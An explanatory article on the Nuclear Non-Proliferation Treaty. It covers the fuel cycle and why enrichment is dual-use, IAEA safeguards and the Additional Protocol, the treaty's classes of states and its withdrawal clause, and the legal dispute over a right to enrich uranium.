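# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's Classes of States, Control of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle, and the Same Structure Applied to Biology and AI

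## The nuclear fuel cycle and the treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, and all but a handful of states are now members. Five members count as nuclear-weapon states. The rest promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, and in return they have a claim on civilian nuclear technology. The words "enrichment" and "reprocessing" appear in none of the treaty's eleven articles, although these are the two industrial processes that produce the material for a weapon. Governments control them mostly through export rules and bilateral agreements.

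The arrangement interests people outside the nuclear field. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, recalls in the magazine Asterisk that the founders of OpenAI foresaw a need for "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, inspects nuclear sites. Any such comparison depends on physical facts about uranium and plutonium.

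### From ore to used fuel

Uranium is about as common as tin, according to the IAEA's brochure *The nuclear fuel cycle*, and Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia mine the most. A mill near the mine crushes the ore and treats it chemically to produce a powder called yellowcake, which is more than 80 percent uranium. Without further processing, yellowcake is useless for a weapon and for most power stations. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, two isotopes (forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight). Reactors get their heat mainly by splitting uranium-235, and most need fuel that contains 3 to 5 percent of it.

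Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. A conversion plant first turns the yellowcake into a gas. The enrichment plant then feeds the gas through fast-spinning cylinders, called centrifuges, which push the heavier isotope towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants link many of them together. A fuel factory turns the enriched product into ceramic pellets and packs these into metal rods, which spend three to six years in a reactor.

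Used fuel leaves the reactor hot, intensely radioactive and chemically different from fresh fuel. According to the IAEA, it is about 96 percent uranium, 3 percent waste and 1 percent plutonium. The plutonium forms in the reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Operators cool the fuel under water for some years. The country can then treat it as waste and plan to bury it, or reprocess it, which means chemically separating the plutonium and the leftover uranium so that both can go into new fuel.

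Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the points at which a civilian industry can produce material for a bomb. A country that runs only mines, fuel factories and power reactors has plenty of uranium, and in time plenty of plutonium locked up in used fuel, but it cannot make a weapon from either without one of the two missing steps. (A few research reactors are an exception, since they run on fuel that is already highly enriched.)

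### Why one plant can serve both ends

Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, even though the percentage of uranium-235 rises least then. In natural uranium, about 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the uranium-238 atoms. Going from 4 to 20 percent means removing another 140, and going from 20 to 90 percent means removing fewer than 30. This calculation ignores losses, and effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but it shows roughly how the work is distributed. The nuclear security specialist Sébastien Philippe explains in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) that the early stages are laborious because there is so much more uranium-238 to remove.

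Published estimates of the enrichment work agree fairly well. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that enriching uranium to 5 percent takes 71 percent of the work needed to make it weapon-grade. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran’s Nuclear Timetable* gives about two-thirds for reactor-grade uranium, and David Albright, in remarks carried by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), gave 70 percent for uranium at 3.5 percent. Roughly two-thirds to 70 percent is therefore a safe estimate for fuel at about 4 percent. For uranium at 20 percent, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) gives about 90 percent. A government with a stock of low-enriched uranium has lawfully done most of the work of producing weapon-grade material, perhaps without intending to build a weapon.

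The machines, like the material, can serve either purpose. A country that has mastered centrifuges can arrange them to make reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A plant's size does not distinguish the two uses either. Power reactors consume fuel by the tonne, and it follows from Holdren's arithmetic that a plant big enough to supply even one has far more capacity than a small weapons programme would need.

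Officials still draw lines through this continuum. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as "highly enriched", and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that the IAEA has historically treated 20 percent as the point at which uranium becomes directly usable in a weapon. Weapon-grade usually means above 90 percent. These thresholds are useful conventions, but they do not establish what the uranium is for, because some research reactors and producers of medical isotopes also use uranium enriched to 90 percent.

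Plutonium raises a similar difficulty at the other end of the cycle, though experts agree less about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation plays down the danger from power reactors, arguing that plutonium makes up only about 1 percent of their used fuel and would take a very long time to accumulate. This argument is hard to accept as it stands, because by Holdren's figures a large reactor takes in some 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, and 1 percent of that is 200 kilograms. SIPRI adds that most mixtures of plutonium isotopes can be used in weapons, though designers prefer some to others. The radioactive fuel around the plutonium keeps it out of reach, but reprocessing plants are built to separate the two.

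Holdren judges reprocessing to be harder to conceal than enrichment, as well as more demanding and more dangerous. Enrichment centrifuges fit into small or buried sites, and the Arms Control Association (2026) cites Iran and North Korea as evidence of how hard such sites are to find. This is one reason enrichment takes up more of the diplomacy than reprocessing does.

Uranium ore is common and reactors are fairly widespread, but very few organisations can enrich uranium on an industrial scale. According to capacity figures in the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, four companies held almost all of the world's capacity in 2022: Russia's Rosatom (about 44 percent), the European firms Urenco and Orano, and China's CNNC.

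### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

At first, governments spread nuclear technology deliberately. After the Second World War the United States proposed a plan for international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach in December 1953, in the speech to the United Nations that gave the Atoms for Peace programme its name. He suggested that the nuclear powers help other countries use the atom for electricity, medicine and agriculture, and that a new international agency take charge of some of the nuclear material. That agency, the IAEA, was founded in 1957, and its two tasks are still to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

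The United States then exported civilian nuclear facilities. Robichaud describes these exports as an extension of American soft power and argues that they sped up many countries' plans for enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who expected eight new nuclear powers within ten years, including Sweden, Australia and Japan.

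The idea of a treaty came from Ireland, a small country with no nuclear programme to protect. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, had pressed the UN General Assembly since 1958 for an agreement to stop the bomb from reaching more states, and in December 1961 the Assembly adopted an Irish resolution without a dissenting vote. The resolution already contained the core of the later treaty. States with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them or the information needed to make them, and states without them would not manufacture or acquire them.

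The treaty depended on agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, and serious negotiation began in Geneva only in 1965. For a time the main obstacle was an American plan for a jointly manned NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet government saw as a way of giving West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. After the plan was dropped, the two powers submitted identical drafts in August 1967, with the article on inspection left blank. Several Western European states already had a common inspectorate, Euratom, and did not want the IAEA to displace it. The drafts of January 1968 filled in the article with a compromise that remains in Article III of the treaty, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It allows states to conclude their agreements with the IAEA individually or "together with other States".

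Governments began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968 in London, Moscow and Washington. It was to take effect once Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other signatories had ratified it, which happened in March 1970. The treaty required a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long it should last, and at that conference in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

### What inspectors check

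Article III obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. To do so, a state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. The IAEA also has narrower agreements, covering only particular facilities or materials, with some states outside the treaty.

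IAEA safeguards work much like an audit. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and provides design information for each facility. Inspectors then compare the facility's operating records with the state's reports to the IAEA. They measure the material, take samples from the surroundings, and install seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, on routine inspections inspectors go only to "strategic points", the places in a facility through which material should flow. If the agency finds a state's explanations inadequate, it can carry out a special inspection.

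Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's totals for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals. These measures are meant to make early detection likely if a government diverts its uranium to build a bomb, but they don't physically prevent it from doing so. If diversion is detected, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can report the state to the UN Security Council, and governments decide how to respond.

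### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

An audit of declared material can miss material that a state does not declare. Iraq was a member of the treaty with a safeguards agreement in force, and inspectors visited its declared sites, but it also built sites that it did not declare. The extent of the programme became known only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had exploited a system that, according to the Arms Control Association, limited inspectors to the facilities and materials that each state chose to declare.

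North Korea's case, a year later, was different because the reactor had been declared. The discrepancy was in the plutonium, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) records the IAEA's 1992 finding that North Korea had diverted some of it. Inspections of declared sites thus detected a violation in North Korea, after missing Iraq's altogether. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* states that safeguards had worked well on declared material but that the agency was poorly equipped to detect anything undeclared.

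Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's governing bodies affirmed that a comprehensive agreement already entitled it to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, but the agency lacked information and access. A reform programme that began in 1993 dealt with part of the problem under existing agreements, through environmental sampling, satellite images and earlier notice of new plants. The remaining measures needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model text for it, the Additional Protocol.

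A state that accepts the Protocol has to report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, including research that involves no nuclear material. It also has to report on the manufacture of sensitive equipment. This matters for enrichment because inspections under a comprehensive agreement apply only where nuclear material is present, according to the Arms Control Association. A workshop that makes centrifuges may never contain any uranium. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and in some cases with two hours' notice. They can also take samples at places the state has not declared.

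The treaty does not require any of this. The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025, against 191 with some kind of safeguards agreement. Some states refuse the Protocol for political reasons. Egypt, for example, will not take on further obligations while Israel stays outside the treaty. Even after a state accepts the Protocol, the IAEA carries out a long evaluation before drawing what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) counted 75 states that had reached this point and 63 that had accepted the Protocol and were still waiting.

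Wider access also does not reduce the capability that states may lawfully have. An inspector can confirm that an enrichment plant has kept to its declared enrichment level and that no uranium is missing, but not what the government will want from the plant in five years. Robichaud believes a patient state could meet all its obligations and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

Iran has tested most parts of this system. It applied the Additional Protocol under a 2015 deal with the United States and other powers, but stopped in 2021, three years after the United States left the deal. It went on to enrich uranium to 60 percent while insisting that its programme was peaceful. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites, and inspectors had still not been able to return to them when the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported to the Board a year later.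 By then the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record from seals, cameras and measurements on which its accounts depend (IAEA 2026). It could not verify the whereabouts of some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared.

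## How the treaty sorts states

Iran must account to the IAEA for that uranium because it joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The United States is also a member, but as a nuclear-weapon state it has no duty under the treaty to admit inspectors. Israel never joined, so it has no such duty either. These differences come from a few clauses, and the one that defines the classes is in an article about signature and ratification.

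### One definition and a date

Article IX(3), in UNODA's text, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Russia later took the Soviet Union's place. The treaty does not define a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the term covers every other state, even one that has built nuclear weapons since.

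Because the definition depends on a past event, it classifies some states oddly. A state that secretly owned an untested bomb in 1966 would count as a non-nuclear-weapon state, as would one that exploded its first bomb in 1968. Britain would remain a nuclear-weapon state even if it scrapped its last warhead, and the treaty's ban on making weapons would still not apply to it.

The words "other nuclear explosive device" date from a time when engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. A device built for digging would also work as a bomb, so the treaty treats the two alike. To compensate non-nuclear-weapon members, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a low price, with no charge for research and development, but no state took up the offer.

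### What each class owes

Article I bars the nuclear-weapon members from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. In Article II, the other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Article III(1) requires only the non-nuclear-weapon members to accept safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon members have each voluntarily accepted some inspection, at facilities they choose.

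| | Nuclear-weapon members | Non-nuclear-weapon members | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which states** | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China | About 185 states | India, Pakistan, Israel, South Sudan; North Korea's position is in dispute |
| **Own weapons** | No ban | May not make, receive or otherwise acquire them (Article II) | No ban under the treaty |
| **Other states' weapons** | May not transfer weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them (Article I) | No express ban on helping others | No duty under the treaty |
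| **Nuclear exports** | Must make safeguards a condition of supply to any non-nuclear-weapon state (Article III(2)) | Same duty | No duty under the treaty |
| **Inspection at home** | Voluntary | Compulsory for all peaceful nuclear material (Article III(1)) | Only under separate agreements |
| **Civilian technology** | Right to develop it and to take part in exchanges (Article IV) | Same right, with special consideration for developing areas | No claim under the treaty |
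| **Disarmament** | Must pursue negotiations (Article VI) | Same duty | No duty under the treaty |
| **Amendments** | Permanent veto (Article VIII) | A vote, and a veto while on the IAEA Board | No vote |

The prohibitions have gaps. Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring weapons to one another, but not from helping one another design them, and the United States and Britain have cooperated on warheads since signing a bilateral agreement in 1958. Article II does not expressly forbid a non-nuclear-weapon member from helping someone else's weapons programme. Such a member must require safeguards on its nuclear exports, which closes part of this gap but does not cover, for example, a scientist's advice on warhead design.

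The word "control" has caused a longer argument. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at bases in several European countries whose pilots train to deliver them, an arrangement known as nuclear sharing. American officials argued in the 1960s that this involved no transfer because the United States would keep control of the bombs unless it decided to go to war, and that the treaty would no longer apply by then. Critics reply that Articles I and II contain no exception for wartime. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) calls the legal problem intractable. The dispute does not change how the treaty classifies states. Germany, for instance, is a non-nuclear-weapon member whether or not the bombs on its soil are lawful.

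### How staying out creates a third class

The treaty names only two classes, which together cover every state. The third group, the states outside the treaty, exists because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A state that stays out makes no promise to forgo weapons, need not accept inspections under Article III(1), and has no claim to the help with civilian technology that Article IV offers members.

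The treaty's definition still applies to states that never joined. India exploded its first device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, and Israel has never acknowledged a test. None of them meets the 1967 condition, so the treaty classes all three as non-nuclear-weapon states even though they have nuclear weapons. After the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution recalling that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty (United Nations, 1998). It urged both to join without conditions, which would have required them to give up the weapons they had just tested.

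This classification affects exports. Articles II and III(1) impose duties on each non-nuclear-weapon state "Party to the Treaty". Article III(2) omits those words when it describes the buyer, and covers supplies to "any non-nuclear-weapon State". A member that sells India uranium, or equipment specially designed to process it, must therefore make sure that safeguards apply, although India never agreed to the treaty. If India counted as a nuclear-weapon state, Article III(2) would not cover the sale.

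The treaty's export rule can be read in two ways. On the looser reading, safeguards have to cover only the material supplied and any nuclear material that the supplied equipment processes or produces. On the stricter reading, "the safeguards required by this Article" are the comprehensive ones that members accept, so a buyer would have to accept safeguards on its whole nuclear programme. Supplier governments did not agree on the stricter condition in the 1970s. *India Pakistan and the NSG*, a paper from King's College London, records that individual suppliers could therefore keep selling nuclear technology to India and Pakistan.

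India's main quarrel with the treaty, according to Raina (2016) in the Indian *Air Power Journal*, is the cut-off, which allows lawful arsenals only to states that had tested before 1967. The objection has force as a complaint about fairness, but it does not change India's legal position. Weiss observes in *India and the NPT* that even after years of closer nuclear cooperation with other governments, India was still not treated as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

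### Why nobody can move up

No state can now meet the 1967 condition, so a sixth nuclear-weapon state would require an amendment, which Article VIII makes close to impossible. Any party can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can require a conference to discuss it. A majority of the parties must then approve it, including every nuclear-weapon state and every other party that was on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal was circulated. The Board has 35 seats, so more than thirty governments have a veto.

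The five nuclear-weapon members and the same Board members have a second veto at ratification, because the amendment takes effect only after a majority of parties, including all of them, has ratified it. It then binds only the states that ratify it. Moving the date to admit India would require the consent of China and of dozens of governments that gave up the option of a bomb themselves. India often has a seat on the Board, but as a non-party it would have no vote on the amendment.

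The same rule lets each of the five nuclear-weapon states block amendments that other members want. For example, a majority of non-nuclear-weapon states could not add a disarmament deadline to the treaty if Russia or the United States refused. Nobody has ever amended the treaty.

Some proposals would give states outside the treaty the duties of nuclear-weapon states without the status. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) published fourteen conditions for admitting non-parties to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that coordinate nuclear export rules. The first would have required an applicant to comply with Articles I, III(2) and VI, as the five do, by promising not to spread nuclear weapons, to export only under safeguards and to negotiate on disarmament. The applicant would have kept its arsenal. The treaty would not have needed amending, because the applicant would have made these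 promises outside it.

### States that do not fit neatly

A state can meet the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state without being a member, as France and China did for 22 years. Both had tested a weapon before the 1967 cutoff, but they didn't join until 1992. Until then they had no duty under Article I, though France had announced in 1968 that it would behave as members did. France was also an important nuclear supplier in this period. It had contracted to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but cancelled the transfer in the 1970s after American pressure. When the two states joined, they needed nobody's permission to enter the privileged class, because the definition already covered them.

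South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s from uranium it had enriched itself, then dismantled them. It joined the treaty in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, but President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose the former arsenal until 1993. Under the treaty's definition, South Africa had been a non-nuclear-weapon state even while it had the bombs, so its legal class never changed. Joining bound it to that class's duties, and inspectors then had to determine whether its declaration accounted for all the material it had produced.

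Ukraine is harder to place. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, although Moscow kept the means to launch them. The Soviet Union, which included Ukraine, had exploded its first bomb well before 1967, so some Ukrainian politicians could argue that their country had inherited the status of a nuclear-weapon state along with the weapons. Russia and the United States wanted only one nuclear successor. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan committed to joining the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. When Ukraine's parliament approved accession in November 1994, it stated that the treaty did not fully cover the situation left by the Soviet collapse. That seems right, because Article IX(3) has no rule for a nuclear-weapon state that breaks apart. Governments settled the matter by negotiation, and the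 last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has also not joined the treaty. It has no nuclear weapons programme, and its absence has attracted little attention. Being outside the treaty therefore doesn't reliably show that a state has nuclear weapons or wants them. South Sudan forgoes the same treaty benefits as Israel, but without the arsenal that makes staying out worthwhile for Israel.

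### How a state leaves

Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member makes this judgement itself, and no other government has to approve. The departing state must give all other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain which events it has in mind.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It had joined in 1985 and gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA asked for a special inspection. It suspended the notice that June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that withdrawal would take effect the next day, because only one day of the notice period remained.

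The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice and using the elapsed days ten years later. On one view, North Korea therefore had to give every member a new three months' notice with a new statement of reasons. A valid new notice in January 2003 would have taken effect by April, so the remaining dispute is about whether North Korea ever gave one. The members have never settled this. Chairs of their review conferences have avoided a ruling, at times by holding North Korea's nameplate themselves, and in 2006 the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. North Korea is either a member that has broken Article II with every bomb it has made, or a former member that used its years in the treaty to advance a weapons programme and then left. In both cases it is a non-nuclear-weapon state as the treaty defines the term, because its first test came in October 2006.

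After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, its politicians spent the autumn arguing over whether to withdraw from the treaty too. Article X would be no great obstacle, since Iran could plainly cite strikes on inspected nuclear sites by a nuclear-weapon member and a nuclear-armed non-party. In September, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had made no decision and still followed the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons, but that nobody knew what the future held (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). By 1 November he was suggesting that Iran could leave if the fighting started again (Sputnik International, *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume*, 2026).

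Iranian members of parliament disagreed about when to leave the treaty. Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw, arguing that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, replied that senior officials had directed that Iran stay. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even debating withdrawal could harm the country. The Egyptian outlet فيتو reported both statements in *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). Ardestani's plan would break the treaty, because Article II forbids Iran to make a nuclear weapon while it is a member.

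As of 23 November 2026, parliament had not acted. Ebrahim Azizi, the head of its national security committee, said that day that deputies had registered several withdrawal bills and could pass one quickly once the country's leadership agreed (РИА Новости, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said the same day that Iran had not decided to withdraw (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出*, 2026). The bills look more like a threat held in reserve than a settled plan. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the American midterm results appeared to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now. However, the event Rezaei had named remained possible. РИА Новости described the conflict as unresolved despite a lull and said fighting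 could resume.

If Iran's parliament voted to leave the treaty, the government would still have to send the notice and wait three months before Iran's membership ended. Its treaty duties would all continue during that time. Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement would then lapse, because it lasts only as long as Iran belongs to the treaty. Leaving would not excuse any breaches Iran committed as a member. Iran would remain a non-nuclear-weapon state, so Article III(2) would still restrict what members could sell it.

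### The members that enrich

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, lists uranium enrichment plants in six of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon members, so these plants are not confined to the five nuclear-weapon members.

| Member | Main enrichment site | Joined the treaty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Pilcaniyeu | 1995 | Small plant that has run intermittently |
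| Brazil | Resende | 1998 | Supplies part of the country's own reactor fuel |
| Germany | Gronau | 1975 | Commercial plant of the European firm Urenco |
| Iran | Natanz and Fordow | 1970 | Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025 |
| Japan | Rokkasho | 1976 | Commercial plant for Japanese power companies |
| Netherlands | Almelo | 1975 | Commercial plant of Urenco |

These states acquired enrichment in different ways. Argentina and Brazil developed it outside the treaty in the 1980s and kept their plants when they joined. Germany and the Netherlands agreed with Britain in 1970 to build centrifuge plants together, five years before either ratified the treaty. Iran built its plants as a member, partly in secret. About 180 other states have made the same promises under Articles II and III and have no enrichment plant.

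## Whether the treaty gives a right to enrich uranium

Germany, Japan and Iran all joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states and made the same promises, but many governments object when Iran enriches uranium and few object when Germany or Japan does. Iran argues that Article IV, which covers peaceful nuclear energy, gives every member a right to enrich. The United States has usually denied this.

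### What Article IV provides

The first paragraph of Article IV, in UNODA's text, provides that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Parties have this right "without discrimination" and must exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II", which prohibit spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. The second paragraph gives parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and commits them to facilitating it.

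Neither paragraph mentions enrichment or reprocessing. That omission is weak evidence against a right to either, because the article doesn't mention reactors, and nobody doubts that members may build reactors.

The opening words, "Nothing in this Treaty", matter more. Mark Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, explains in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026) that the treaty recognises the right without granting it. States already had the right as part of their sovereignty, and Article IV only prevents anyone from reading the treaty as taking it away. Limits can still come from elsewhere, such as a Security Council resolution. A government can also agree not to use the right, temporarily or permanently, even though the treaty calls it "inalienable".

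### A freedom to build and a claim to be supplied

A "right to enrich" could be a freedom, meaning that a member breaks no rule by building and running its own plant. It could also be a claim, meaning that other members owe it a plant, or the equipment and knowledge to build one. A state can have the freedom without the claim.

The negotiating record is strong evidence against a right to enrich. Some countries proposed amendments that would have listed specific fuel-cycle rights and obliged suppliers to provide fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them, according to Goodman. He adds that the United States made clear that the promise to facilitate exchange would not override export controls or compel a supplier to provide anything. Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, told the treaty's 2005 review conference that the words "fullest possible" imply that cooperation may be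 limited. Sokolski's *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010), a collection of essays by critics of the broad reading of Article IV, quotes the speech.

Members have some claim under the second paragraph, but only to cooperation in general. Some of this cooperation comes as IAEA assistance in areas such as cancer treatment and pest control. The agency's yearly spending on this assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. Under this paragraph, a supplier would find it hard to justify refusing all cooperation with a law-abiding member, but much easier to justify selling it reactors and fuel while withholding centrifuges.

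Several governments have nevertheless argued that this freedom implies the claim. Cuba told the 2005 review conference that export controls violated the treaty and "should cease". In 2009 Iran asked for compensation for the harm such controls had done to its programme. In 2015, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, Iran claimed a right to "a full national nuclear fuel-cycle" and concluded that unilateral export controls on dual-use technology broke the treaty, as Ford recounts in New Paradigms Forum's *The 2015 NPT Review Conference and the Nonproliferation Regime*.

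Even if the treaty gives a right to enrich uranium, that right would not oblige other states to supply the technology. A government that refuses to sell centrifuges leaves the buyer as free as before to build its own. That freedom is of little use to a country without the engineers to do so, which is a fair complaint about the bargain, but the negotiators could have adopted a duty to supply and chose not to.

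Robert Zarate's chapter in the Sokolski volume may make the opposite mistake. It argues that because exporters have no duty to provide any particular technology, importers have no right "to receive or otherwise acquire" it. This is sound for technology that a country buys. But if "otherwise acquire" includes building a plant at home, the argument fails, because a seller's duties have no bearing on what a country may make for itself.

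### The case for a freedom to enrich

Daniel Joyner, a law professor, defended the wide reading of Article IV in a debate with Ford that the Carnegie Endowment (2011) hosted. Iran and many non-aligned governments take a similar view. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state may do whatever international law does not forbid.
2. The treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon members to make or acquire nuclear explosives, and it obliges them to accept safeguards, but it does not forbid enrichment.
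3. Enriching uranium for reactor fuel is part of producing nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.
4. Members may therefore enrich uranium under safeguards for peaceful purposes, and Article IV prevents anyone from reading the treaty otherwise.

Under the Lotus principle, named after a 1927 judgment about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Ford replied that the principle does not apply here. Non-nuclear-weapon states accepted that peaceful use must conform to Articles I and II, so in his view they cannot claim the right while violating those articles. This argument works only against a government that is seeking a bomb, since one that only wants reactor fuel can accept it and go on enriching.

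The strongest evidence that the treaty permits enrichment is US Senate testimony by William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He said that neither enrichment nor the stockpiling of fissionable material for a peaceful programme would violate Article II, as long as both were under safeguards. He gave the same answer about plutonium-fuelled reactors. The physicist James Acton reproduces the testimony in *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008).

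According to Goodman, American negotiators had told other governments the same thing about enrichment. He considers their statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together and jointly chaired the talks. Acton is more cautious and grants that one paragraph of Senate testimony hardly settles a question of international law. But later practice is consistent with Foster's testimony. Germany and the Netherlands have enriched uranium as members for about fifty years, and the other members have not treated this as a breach.

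The argument is weakest where it assumes a peaceful purpose. Foster's own test for whether a state was "manufacturing" a weapon depended on the state's purpose. Facts showing that an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation, and safeguards would help reduce suspicion but not settle the question. A centrifuge plant could therefore be lawful in one country while an identical plant in another was unlawful from the start. Acton adds that peaceful intent is impossible to determine in practice.

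Joyner has also criticised the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export criteria, which he thinks rest on mistaken interpretations of the treaty that give too little weight to peaceful use (Arms Control Wonk (2011)). The Lotus principle supports this criticism less well, because if states may do whatever the law does not forbid, suppliers may also decline to sell.

### The case against

Ford set out the opposing argument at length in his own chapter of the Sokolski volume. In outline:

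1. The treaty exists mainly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Article IV is subject to Articles I and II.
2. The preamble promises members the "benefits" of peaceful nuclear technology, which they can enjoy without owning every kind of plant.
3. Safeguards protect other countries only if they reveal misuse early enough for governments to respond.
4. Inspectors cannot reliably give that much warning at enrichment and reprocessing plants.
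5. Article IV therefore gives no right to such plants, and governments should decide case by case who can safely have them.

Ford traces this approach to the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would have owned every "dangerous" activity, including enrichment, and could have moved the line between safe and dangerous as knowledge improved. Zarate finds a closer model in Article V, which offered non-nuclear-weapon members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without giving them the devices. He reads the treaty as giving members a right to make nuclear fuel only if doing so is economically beneficial, carries a low risk of proliferation and can be effectively safeguarded.

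The claim about warning time has considerable support. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade, so a government with a large plant and a stock of fuel could make weapons-grade uranium quickly. Henry Sokolski, the volume's editor, adds that even at declared fuel-making sites the IAEA loses track of many bombs' worth of material each year.

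The legal steps are less convincing. The comparison with peaceful explosions can support the opposite conclusion, because the drafters banned explosive devices by name and offered a substitute. They could have done the same for enrichment, and some delegates wanted them to move in that direction. In February 1966 Alva Myrdal of Sweden described the development of a weapon as "a long ladder with many rungs" and worried that a ban on manufacture alone would come too late. A month later the Burmese delegate argued that renouncing nuclear weapons would in effect mean giving up the production of fissionable material. The 1968 treaty bans the manufacture of weapons and puts the earlier steps under inspection.

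Sokolski and Squassoni write that when diplomats raised the danger of fuel-making, others assured them that the treaty would deal with it later, which it never did. They present this as evidence that the negotiators never agreed on a right to make fuel, but it is at least as good evidence that the negotiators never agreed on a ban. Sokolski and Squassoni also write that some countries demanded recognition of a right to the "entire fuel cycle" and did not get it. The treaty thus neither promises nor prohibits enrichment, and it leaves states as free to enrich as they were before joining.

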